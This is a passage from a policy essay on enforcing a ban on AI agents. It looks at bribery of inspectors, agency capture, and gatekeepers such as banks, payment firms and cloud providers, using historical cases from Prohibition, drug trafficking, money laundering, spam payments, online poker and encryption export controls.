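The last three were very profitable, and in each case some countries held back while others went ahead. The two that people avoided almost everywhere offered little private profit. Cloning also carried a high risk of failed pregnancies and unhealthy children, which would have deterred most customers even if it had been legal. Nuclear power is harder to judge because regulation raised its cost, which removed some of the profit that would have led companies to build more.

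The list therefore gives little support to the idea that the world often forgoes large profits without leaving a trace. It does suggest that restraint is easier before an industry exists. Nobody had a fortune invested in human cloning, whereas slave traders, planters and shipowners had much to lose and fought abolition for decades. AI agents already have paying customers and wealthy suppliers, so banning today's agents would be more like abolishing the slave trade than avoiding cloning. A ban on a kind of agent that no company yet sells would have fewer opponents, though developers who expected large profits from it would still resist.

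## How do prohibition profits corrupt the people who enforce a ban?

Violators can use the profits of an illegal trade to bribe the officials who are supposed to stop it. When a smuggler pays a customs officer to let a shipment through, both gain and neither has a reason to report it, so bribery is hard to discover. The smuggler can afford to offer up to the whole gain from evading the ban, which may be far more than enough to make the officer risk a salary, a career and prison.

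### The price of an official

Let *b* be the bribe, *q* the chance that someone exposes the official, and *L* everything the official would then lose, including future pay, pension, reputation and liberty. If an exposed official also forfeits the bribe, one who cares only about money will accept when

(1 − *q*)*b* > *qL*

If an official has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, and would then lose $1 million as well as the bribe, any bribe above about $111,000 leaves the official better off on average. A violator who expects to gain $10 million can pay that with about 1 per cent of the gain.

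| Chance of exposure | Minimum bribe if the official would lose $1 million | Minimum bribe if the official would lose $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111,000 | $556,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $45 million |

Many officials would refuse at any price. But a violator may need only one who will accept, and can sometimes choose whom to approach.

Bribery can undo deterrence completely. By the earlier threshold, someone who would gain $10 million by breaking the law and lose $10 million if caught should obey it when the detection probability exceeds 50 per cent. But if inspectors take $500,000 bribes to stay silent, a violator they catch pays the bribe and keeps the other $9.5 million. Breaking the law is then profitable even if inspectors find every violation.

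### High pay and forfeitable pensions

Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives a simple version of the model. An official earns a wage *w* and can take a bribe *b*, with probability *q* of being caught. An official who is caught loses the bribe and has to take another job that pays *v*. The official stays honest if the expected loss of wages, *q*(*w* − *v*), is at least as large as the expected gain from the bribe, (1 − *q*)*b*.

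An inspector who earns $50,000 a year more than in any other job, and has 20 years left to work, would lose $1 million if dismissed. In the last year before retirement, the inspector would lose only $50,000, and the smallest bribe worth taking falls to about $5,600. Becker and Stigler therefore added a large pension that a dishonest official forfeits. To spare taxpayers the expense, they suggested charging recruits an entrance fee for such a desirable job, though few recruits could afford a large one.

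High pay works best against small bribes. To make an official refuse a $10 million bribe when the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the government would have to offer a salary and pension worth $90 million that the official would lose if caught. At a 50 per cent chance, $10 million would be enough. Neither sum is realistic, so a government facing very rich violators has to rely on prison terms and a high chance of exposure.

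### Silver or lead

Drug traffickers in Colombia offered officials a choice of *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models what happens when criminals can use both. An official who refuses is punished, so a smaller bribe is enough. If the official in the first example considers the threat as bad as losing $50,000, the minimum bribe drops from $111,000 to about $56,000. If the threat is as bad as losing $100,000, the official will give in without a bribe.

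In the model, a criminal group has to carry out its threat only against officials who refuse, so it rarely has to do so where most officials give in. Threats also reduce the bribes the group has to pay, so small bribes can be a sign of severe intimidation. The lower bribes make corruption worthwhile for groups that could not otherwise have afforded it. Even officials who take the money end up worse off than if nobody had approached them, which discourages capable people from seeking the job.

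Threats can drive many officials from office with few killings, as they did in Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC guerrillas demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later they had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. When Colombian judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of higher pay.

*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) tested how higher pay affects politicians where organised crime is active. In Italy, mayors and other members of a town's executive earn 28.6 per cent more if the town has over 5,000 residents. Towns just above and just below that line are otherwise similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of pay. The better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts because the pay changed their behaviour, not because it attracted better candidates. But criminals were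 6.3 percentage points more likely to attack them, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026).

AI companies are unlikely to use violence against inspectors, but Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats. A company could sue an inspector personally or make it known that no AI laboratory will ever hire that person. Legal immunity would protect honest inspectors from these lawsuits but make corrupt ones harder to punish.

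### Dismissals in the Prohibition Bureau

The Wickersham Commission, which President Herbert Hoover appointed to study law enforcement, examined the federal Prohibition service. By June 1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, or one for every eleven appointments. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery and perjury. These were only the offenders the service had discovered, and the commission thought it impossible to tell what share of all offenders they were.

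The service had other problems besides temptation. In 1920 most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. On average, 40 per cent of enforcement staff had to be replaced each year, and even key staff had no special training until 1927. When Congress brought the service under civil service rules that year, 59 per cent of the serving staff who took the entrance examination failed it.

Dismissals for cause then fell from 197 in the 1928 fiscal year to 85 in 1930, although the service grew from 3,846 employees to 4,386. Better recruits and higher pay may explain the fall. Supervisors may also have been discovering a smaller share of the offences.

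### Police who worked for traffickers

The most senior drug enforcer convicted of helping traffickers is probably Genaro García Luna, who ran Mexico's federal police as secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012. In 2023 a New York jury found that he had worked for the Sinaloa Cartel, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York reported in *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced* (2024) that, in return for the cartel's money, federal police guarded its members, lent them uniforms and badges, warned them of investigations, and unloaded cocaine from planes at Mexico City's airport. García Luna has appealed, and *Genaro García Luna* (Vázquez, 2026) gives the second week of November as a tentative hearing date.

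Prosecutors said the bribes came to millions of dollars and helped the cartel send more than a million kilograms of cocaine to the United States. Even if the bribes had totaled $100 million, the cartel would have paid him less than $100 a kilogram, which is less than 1% of the roughly $13,500 that smuggling added to the price of a kilogram in 1990.

Bribing junior officials also costs traffickers little. Jesse Garcia, an American border officer, took at least $10,000 for each vehicle of drugs he let through, according to HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*. The Los Angeles Times' *Louis Vuitton clothes and Vegas hotels* (2024) reports that in August 2023 he waved through a car carrying 216 kilograms of cocaine and nearly four kilograms of fentanyl. At the 1990 rate, smuggling that much cocaine would have added $2.9 million to its price,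 about 300 times the $10,000 bribe. Traffickers can choose among many officers, so they seldom have to offer any of them a large share of the profit.

Garcia received nine years in prison. His co-defendant, Diego Bonillo, received 15, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, in *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced*. In October 2025 a judge in Arizona sentenced a Border Patrol agent to six and a half years in prison. The agent had expected to receive about $20,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona, in *Former Border Patrol Agent Sentenced to 6 ½ Years in Prison* (2025), called such cases "the rare exception".

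In April 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged the governor of Sinaloa and nine other current and former officials with helping the cartel. Its announcement, *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged* (2026), alleges that the state's deputy attorney general received about $11,000 a month and a city police commander about $1,600. No court has yet tested these accusations. The governor denied them and stepped down temporarily, according to PBS News' *Mexican governor and mayor step down after U.S. drug trafficking indictments* (2026).

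Convictions cannot show how common corruption is, because their number depends on how hard anyone looks for it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Associated Press had counted at least 16 US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agents who faced federal charges in the previous decade. Some of those charges had nothing to do with bribery. A country can also have many corrupt officials and few trials if its prosecutors are corrupt too, and García Luna was convicted by a foreign court rather than one in his own country.

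### Agencies that live on seizures

Enforcers can also stop serving a ban's purpose without taking bribes. An outside interest can gain control of an agency, which political scientists call capture, and an agency's own budget can distort its work in much the same way.

American law rewards police forces for drug enforcement by letting them keep much of the cash and property they seize. But a dealer's car holds drugs before a sale and money after it, so a force gains more by stopping the car after the drugs have reached their buyers.

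Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, compared police seizures with local budgets. They found that county governments cut police funding when seizures rose, which took away part of the reward. Police seized more where they gained more after those cuts. Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011) found that police forces in states with stricter limits on forfeiture received more money through a federal programme that shares the proceeds of joint cases. The police were using the programme to avoid their own states' limits.

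Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, argued that officials may pursue large penalties even when their salaries are fixed and their agencies don't keep the money, because the totals are easy to count and make them look successful.

An agency that depends on penalties may not want to deter everyone. Suppose 100 firms break a rule, inspectors catch 20 per cent of them, and each firm caught pays the agency $1 million. The agency collects $20 million. If catching 50 per cent deterred all but ten firms, it would collect $5 million. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on this reasoning to argue that governments may be unable to get strict monitoring from enforcers they pay per detection.

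An AI agent inspectorate funded by fines would have the same incentive to leave some violators in business. It would also prefer pursuing rich firms that made minor mistakes to pursuing a small group with no money and a dangerous system.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), noticed that industries often supported costly regulations. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using two groups that supported laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking and gave the laws their moral justification, while bootleggers profited from having less competition.

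Companies with licences to sell AI services could similarly support a ban on agents because it would remove their competitors. Their support might help the ban survive. Chemical companies that expected to sell CFC substitutes, for example, had less reason to fight the ozone treaty. But the licensed AI companies would also want officials to interpret the ban in their favour. A large company might ask officials to define "agent" so that it covered a rival's product but not its own, or to require safety tests that only large companies could afford. If a research exemption let only a few laboratories run agents, those laboratories would gain by keeping others out.

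Other firms would lobby to loosen the ban, which can also succeed without any crime. Chipmakers have opposed American limits on chip exports, some of which the government later reversed. Yandle cites research that found the FTC was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of members of Congress who oversaw it. A data centre that brought jobs to such a district might get similar protection.

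Prosecutors can do little about lawful lobbying. Legislators can require public votes on exemptions and published reasons for each licence, which would make it harder to weaken a ban quietly. Neither requirement would stop a government that openly wanted to relax the rules.

### Rotation, second checks and outside inspectors

Governments often move officials between posts so that they cannot build a lasting relationship with the people they inspect. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could bribe another. Bribes fell significantly when players met a new partner each round. Real officials may find ways around rotation. Jesse Garcia told smugglers which lane he would be working in, and swapped duties with colleagues when he was in the wrong place. Rotation also moves inspectors on just as they begin to understand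 a complicated site.

Overlapping agencies make bribery harder mainly because some officials will refuse a bribe. Five bribes of $111,000 cost only $556,000, which is little to a violator who stands to gain $10 million. But if one official in five is incorruptible, a violator who must silence five independent officials has only a 33 per cent chance that all five can be bribed. Garcia, for instance, let the car with 216 kilograms of cocaine into the country, but officers at another checkpoint searched it later that day.

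Overlap can also fail because agencies distrust each other. During Prohibition, the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and the Prohibition Bureau all belonged to the Treasury and worked against liquor smuggling. The Wickersham Commission found that the older services did not readily cooperate with the Prohibition Bureau, partly because they did not respect it.

Who pays the inspectors also matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer dirty factories as clean, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

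A ban on AI agents could use the same design, with an international body choosing and paying the inspectors. This would avoid the conflict of interest that made national inspectors ineffective on Soviet whaling ships, where the inspectors' own government wanted the illegal catch. However, governments would have to let foreigners into their most secret laboratories, and international inspectors can be bribed too.

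More frequent checks help too, but only partly. In an experiment with road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages, raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). Officials still diverted a good deal of money, even though they knew the auditors were coming.

### Rewards for informers

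A reward gives the people inside a secret operation a reason to expose it. The American government pays people who report fraud against it a share of the money recovered, and health care fraud often qualifies because the government pays many medical bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed 41 per cent of corporate frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

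Rewards for reporting a violation work best when many people know about it. The firm in the earlier example gained $1.75 million a year by using banned agents. If 20 employees knew and each could collect $100,000 by reporting the firm, it might have to pay them $2 million to keep quiet, which is more than it gained in a year. A laboratory that gained $3.3 billion a year could afford to pay much more. If 500 people knew, the reward would have to exceed $6.6 million each before keeping them quiet cost more than the laboratory gained in a year.

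Large rewards may lead people to invent violations or plant evidence, so investigators need proof beyond an informer's word. Informers also need protection, sometimes from corrupt police. In the Sinaloa case, prosecutors allege that the police commander helped kidnap a DEA source and the source's relative, whom cartel members then tortured and killed. A government that secretly runs AI agents itself will not reward anyone for revealing them.

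### Inspectors whom the industry wants to hire

Inspectors would need to understand AI well enough to tell a forbidden agent from a permitted service, and the companies they inspect would pay far more for the same skills. Financial regulators already have this problem. Au, Barnes and Tremblay, who studied capped pay at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cite a 22 per cent gap between federal and private salaries. The gap would probably be much wider for leading AI researchers.

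Becker and Stigler's remedy relies on dismissal leaving an inspector worse off, and a wide pay gap can reverse that. If an inspector earns $200,000 and a laboratory would pay $1 million, an inspector dismissed for laziness or leniency could end up earning more. A bribery conviction would still be a disaster, because it would rule out the laboratory job as well as end the current one. Such inspectors may therefore be hard to bribe with cash.

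The prospect of a better-paid job at a company can itself influence inspectors. An extra $800,000 a year for five years adds up to $4 million, and a company that hires a former inspector usually breaks no law. The company doesn't have to promise anything if inspectors know that companies avoid hiring people who have caused them trouble. But if companies want to hire experts who know how inspections work, the same prospect may encourage an ambitious inspector to be thorough. Yandle observed that enforcers tend to bring cases that raise their future earnings.

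Governments could ban inspectors from joining the industry for several years after they leave. In this example, a five-year ban would cost an inspector $4 million, and many experts would refuse the job unless the government made up the difference.

Matching the industry's pay might be simpler. Two hundred experts at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 6 per cent of what a single large laboratory might gain by breaking the ban. Getting political approval would be harder than finding the money, because legislators would have to pay inspectors several times as much as judges or generals.

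An inspectorate could also manage with fewer experts if technicians counted chips and checked electricity meters, leaving experts only the cases that require judgment. Fixed tests like these also give officials less discretion to sell, which makes corruption less attractive in Dal Bó and colleagues' model. But a laboratory could design an agent to pass a fixed test, so some inspectors would still need enough freedom to investigate whatever looked suspicious.

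## Can banks and payment companies enforce a ban?

Governments can also make private firms enforce a ban, instead of hiring every inspector themselves. These firms, called gatekeepers, include banks and cloud providers, and the law requires them to refuse to serve violators or to report them. For example, a cocaine dealer may never meet a police officer but has to put the money somewhere, and the bank that takes the deposits may notice suspicious activity.

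### Punishing the firm that could have said no

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit an offence nor gain most from it, but who could prevent it. His examples included accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire illegal immigrants. He thought such liability made sense under four conditions:

- The state cannot deter the offenders themselves with any penalty it can realistically impose.
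- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse.
- Gatekeepers can reliably stop the offence, even if offenders look for a way around them.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect offences at a reasonable cost.

Gatekeepers are often easier to deter than offenders because they gain so little from each offence. Suppose a hidden seller of AI agents makes $1 million a year, its payment company earns $30,000 in fees, and each would lose $3 million if caught. By the earlier threshold formula, the chance of being caught must be at least 25 per cent to deter the seller, but 1 per cent is enough to deter the payment company.

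That advantage shrinks if the seller shares the profit. If the seller paid the company an extra $500,000 a year, the detection probability needed to deter the company would rise to 15 per cent. The seller can instead look for a careless company rather than bribe a careful one. If there are 50 payment companies and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 refuse is about 8 per cent.

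### What banks have to do

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. Laws against it require banks to do three things:

1. Identify each customer, including the people who own or control a company, and check the names against sanctions lists. Bankers call this "know your customer".
2. Monitor accounts for activity that does not fit the customer, such as a small café that deposits more cash than it could plausibly earn.
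3. Report suspicious activity to a government office without telling the customer. American institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up one by one.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets the international standards. Its assessors check both a country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them by a deadline go on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF asks other countries to take extra precautions or countermeasures against them. In October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the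 black list. That left 18 countries on the grey list, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists work because banks elsewhere become wary of the countries on them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP. A ban on AI agents could use similar lists, but like the ozone treaty's trade rules, they would put little pressure on the largest economies.

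### A dollar recovered for every hundred spent

The results look dismal when measured by the money recovered. According to UN News' *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 2009 criminal proceeds, excluding tax evasion, at $2.1 trillion. Governments seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of illicit flows. The New Zealand financial news site interest.co.nz gives the UN's figure as 0.2 per cent.

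Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, found that anti-money laundering rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. According to his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol warned that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive, but even if the figures were wrong by a factor of ten, the costs would still far exceed the sums recovered.

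The best reply is that seizures are the wrong measure, because anti-money-laundering controls also raise the cost of moving money that is never seized. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) cites six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia as cash. They paid about 3 per cent to change small notes into €500 notes and another 2 to 3 per cent to each courier. With air fares, losses and profits, moving the money cost 10 to 15 per cent of its value, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 per cent. In the price formula, this expense is part of the avoidance cost.

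Six operations that the police happened to catch cannot show what most traffickers pay. If the controls cost all criminals 10 per cent of their income, the total would be $300 billion a year on Pol's figures, about as much as compliance costs. But that would benefit society only if it reduced crime, and some of the money goes to other criminals. Pol also thought the controls should be judged by how much crime they prevent, and complained that nobody was measuring this.

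Other assessments are closer to Pol's. Judge and Kashyap (2024) described the American system as expensive and seemingly far from effective, but acknowledged that its effects are hard to measure. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, El Khoury (2026) wrote that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering, which remains at roughly 2 to 5 per cent of world output. That range is wide enough that laundering could have halved and still be within it.

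The gatekeepers of an agent ban would have to make illegal agents hard to buy, sell or run. The ban could succeed without confiscating anything, because its aim would not be to recover money.

### How TD Bank failed

In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, because managers wanted to keep compliance spending flat.

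Bribery played a part too. One launderer gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards while moving about $470 million through the bank, or 12 cents for every $1,000. But the larger failure didn't depend on bribes. Monitoring costs money every year, while a penalty may never come, and if one does, the managers who saved the money may already have left.

The penalty was more than four times what the networks had laundered, yet the threat of such a penalty had not persuaded the bank to monitor properly. Regulators also capped the size of its American retail business, which could hurt the bank more than the fine. As with street crime, earlier detection might have done more to prevent the offense than a heavier punishment.

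### Lawful customers turned away

Heavy penalties can also make banks and payment companies too cautious. If a bank earns $200 a year from a small account and would lose $1 million if the customer turned out to be a launderer, it is better off closing the account whenever it thinks the risk is above about one in 5,000. If the customer is honest, the bank loses only $200, but the customer may no longer be able to run a business. Charities in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home have often lost their accounts for this reason.

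Even a good test produces many false alarms when violators are rare. Suppose a cloud provider has a million business customers and 1,000 of them run banned agents. A test that catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 20,880 customers, of whom 96 per cent had done nothing wrong.

Governments can also use gatekeepers against people who have broken no law. James Broughel, an economist who writes on regulation, describes Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging the harm to legitimate firms. Broughel blames the choice of targets rather than the method. He thinks pressure on gatekeepers is defensible when a public law defines the forbidden conduct. An agent ban would meet that condition, but gatekeepers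 would still have to guess which customers were breaking the ban.

### Three banks behind the spam

Payment firms have had clearer success against spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica goods and software. They wanted to find the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. Sellers could register a new web address within minutes for a few dollars, and they had many hosting companies to choose from. But just three banks handled the card payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

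A seller who loses a bank has to persuade another to open a merchant account, which can take weeks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when brand owners exploited this dependence on banks. Investigators bought the goods, saw which bank received the money, and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank if it kept the seller as a customer. Persistent complaints left many sellers unable to take cards, and some closed. One marketer wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The sellers who stayed in business changed banks and screened orders for investigators, and the screening lost them genuine customers.

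Several conditions made this work. A test purchase proved the offence, since no legal seller would offer the same pills or pirated software. Brand owners had a reason to keep complaining, and the card networks had power over banks worldwide. Most buyers were ordinary people who wouldn't buy if they couldn't pay by card. A shop that sold illegal AI agents to the public would be vulnerable in the same way.

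### Poker money disguised as golf balls

American action against online gambling took longer, because customers wanted to keep playing and the companies had money to spend on evasion. In 2006 Congress banned gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets, and told banks and card companies to block those payments. PartyGaming, a leading poker company listed in London, left the American market at once and lost more than half its stock market value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and won many of PartyGaming's customers.

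In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three poker companies and several people who had processed their payments. They alleged that the companies had disguised bets as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from sham online shops. When banks grew suspicious, the companies allegedly looked for small banks in financial trouble, and a part-owner of one in Utah agreed to process poker payments in return for a $10 million investment.

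The prosecutions drove the largest poker sites out of the country five years after the law passed, though some offshore sites still take American bets, often in cryptocurrency. Before that, the company most willing to obey the law had left, and its competitors had gained by staying. If an agent ban relied on payment firms, cautious suppliers could similarly leave first while reckless ones grew for a time.

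### Stablecoins

Cryptocurrency lets people send money without a bank. Criminals now favour stablecoins, digital tokens whose value usually follows the dollar, so that their savings do not rise and fall with Bitcoin. Most of the illegal activity that investigators identify on public cryptocurrency ledgers involves stablecoins, according to FATF (2026).

Some companies still have control over stablecoins. The issuer can often freeze a token, and the exchanges that swap tokens for ordinary money can check their customers. FATF's "travel rule" requires such firms to pass on the sender's and recipient's names. By 2026, 83 per cent of the countries that answered FATF's survey had put the rule into law, up from 73 per cent a year earlier, but almost half of the countries with the rule in law had not yet taken any action to enforce it.

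Users can avoid these firms by keeping tokens in their own digital wallets and trading directly with each other. They can also use "decentralised finance", in which software carries out the trades. Of 142 countries, 44 told FATF that their rules covered decentralised finance, but only two had licensed or registered such a business. FATF also reported that a financial group with criminal links was developing a stablecoin designed to resist freezing.

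Countries that ban cryptocurrency businesses altogether have done no better. FATF found that they had made no progress in punishing firms that operate illegally. A government that bans an industry may have no staff who know it and no licensed firms to report illegal rivals. A ban on AI agents would leave a large legal AI industry in place, so regulators would keep more of that expertise.

### Which firms could see an AI agent?

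A firm can refuse to serve an illegal agent only if it can recognise one. Four kinds of firm might see part of what an agent does:

| Gatekeeper | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Customers who pay for an illegal agent, and purchases the agent makes | Agents a company runs only for itself |
| Company that hosts the AI model | Requests and answers, including long chains of them | Models running on other computers |
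| Cloud provider that rents out chips | Who rents them, how many and for how long | What the chips are computing, if the customer keeps it private |
| App store | Apps offered for phones | Websites and a company's internal software |

Payment companies could act against businesses that sell agents openly, as they did against spam. They could do almost nothing about a firm that used agents internally, because its bank statements would show only a smaller wage bill. App stores could keep illegal agents off most people's phones, which would help prevent a mass market but would hardly affect companies.

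The company hosting the model can most easily detect an agent, because it can see each answer lead to the next request. But a customer could use one host for the planning and another for the individual steps, so that each would see only bounded tasks. Hosts could compare records to catch this, but that would greatly reduce their customers' privacy.

Cloud providers know less about the work, but there are only a few of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, a concentration similar to that of the spammers' three banks. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends checks aimed at customers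 who use the most computing power.

Such checks are more practical for large customers than for small ones. A $100 check adds little to the bill of someone who rents 10,000 chips, but it would double the bill of someone who rents one chip for 40 hours at $2.50 an hour. An identity check also reveals only who the customer is, so a respectable company with genuine documents would pass and could then run whatever it liked.

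### Agents with money of their own

All these checks assume that a person or company is responsible for the agent. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the economist Tyler Cowen and his co-author Sonia Farrell Pearson consider what happens when nobody is. They call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally responsible person or institution. Its owner may have died, set it loose on purpose or hidden behind a shell company.

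Their August 2026 essay explores whether such agents would cause less harm if they had to hold money that a court could take. This could work only if an agent kept a lasting identity, money affected its choices, and courts could reach its funds. AI agents cannot legally own anything today, so the scheme would need new law. Cowen and Pearson would enforce it through the firms an agent depends on. Computing providers would demand proof of registration, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent might be liable for the harm it did. They cite the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan's suggestion to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away.

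They concede that an agent could still use stolen credentials, private hardware, cryptocurrency or a provider that ignores the rules, or pay a person to open an account. The scheme would therefore mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". Even a hidden currency has limits, though, because somebody has to exchange it for ordinary money to buy electricity and chips.

Broughel accepts these gaps as normal, since false identities and shell companies have not led governments to abandon bank rules. He would judge the system by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. He also suggests charging a small fee on each transaction an agent makes, to discourage high-volume abuse. At one cent each, ten million spam messages would cost $100,000. But an agent that needed only 100 transactions to do serious harm would pay $1, so the fee would do little to enforce a ban meant to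 prevent every instance.

Registration under Cowen and Pearson's scheme would also give an agent lawful access to banks and computing power, so its operator would have a reason to come forward. Under a ban, no agent could register, so every operator would have to use the hidden channels, which would then attract more customers and investment. However, most violators of a ban would be people and companies with property and reputations to lose, so the law would not need to deter the software itself.

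Some governments are moving towards registration instead of prohibition. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents own and run companies, though several American states have considered laws to deny AI legal personhood. Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, and Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, have proposed a new type of legal entity for agents (*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, 2026). Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register that would help courts find who is responsible for an agent and make sure money is available to settle claims.

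These proposals could make a later ban easier or harder to enforce. Enforcers could use a register to find many agents, and firms would already have systems for checking them. But banks and cloud providers would by then be earning fees from registered agents, which would give them a reason to oppose the ban. The register would also omit agents that people run on their own hardware from openly published models. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that checks on rented computing power cannot reach these agents.

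## Can governments stop software from spreading?

Banks and cloud providers can refuse a customer, but they can't stop someone from running a program already copied onto a private computer. The US government faced this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Banks need it to move money safely, but criminals and foreign armies can use it to hide their plans. After a decade of conflict, the government dropped nearly all its export controls on encryption.

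### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, governments were almost the only buyers of serious encryption, and American export law classed it as a munition. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key, which unscrambles it. This made encryption practical for ordinary people and businesses.

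The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain the research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman's group could break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and went ahead.

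Officials had more success restricting products, as Diffie and Landau explained in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). A company needed a separate licence for each export, and approval took weeks or months. The company also had to name the final customer, which companies that sold through resellers often couldn't do.

In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, then the government's own standard for unclassified data, would have taken the same machine more than 5,000 years.

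### A program printed as a book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation.

Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a book. It chose a typeface that scanners could read easily, so that people could turn the printed code back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book, and Diffie and Landau suspected that this helped end the case against Zimmermann. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program without breaking American law.

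The encryption program PGP had to leave the United States only once, because people abroad could then copy it for free. Enforcers therefore could not raise its price by seizing some copies, as they can with drugs such as cocaine, where smugglers have to get every shipment past the police.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the White House instead proposed telephones with a "Clipper chip", which would protect calls with strong, 80-bit encryption. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, which police could use to listen in. Each call would carry a block of data identifying the key police needed. The receiving chip would check this block and would not decrypt the call if the check failed.

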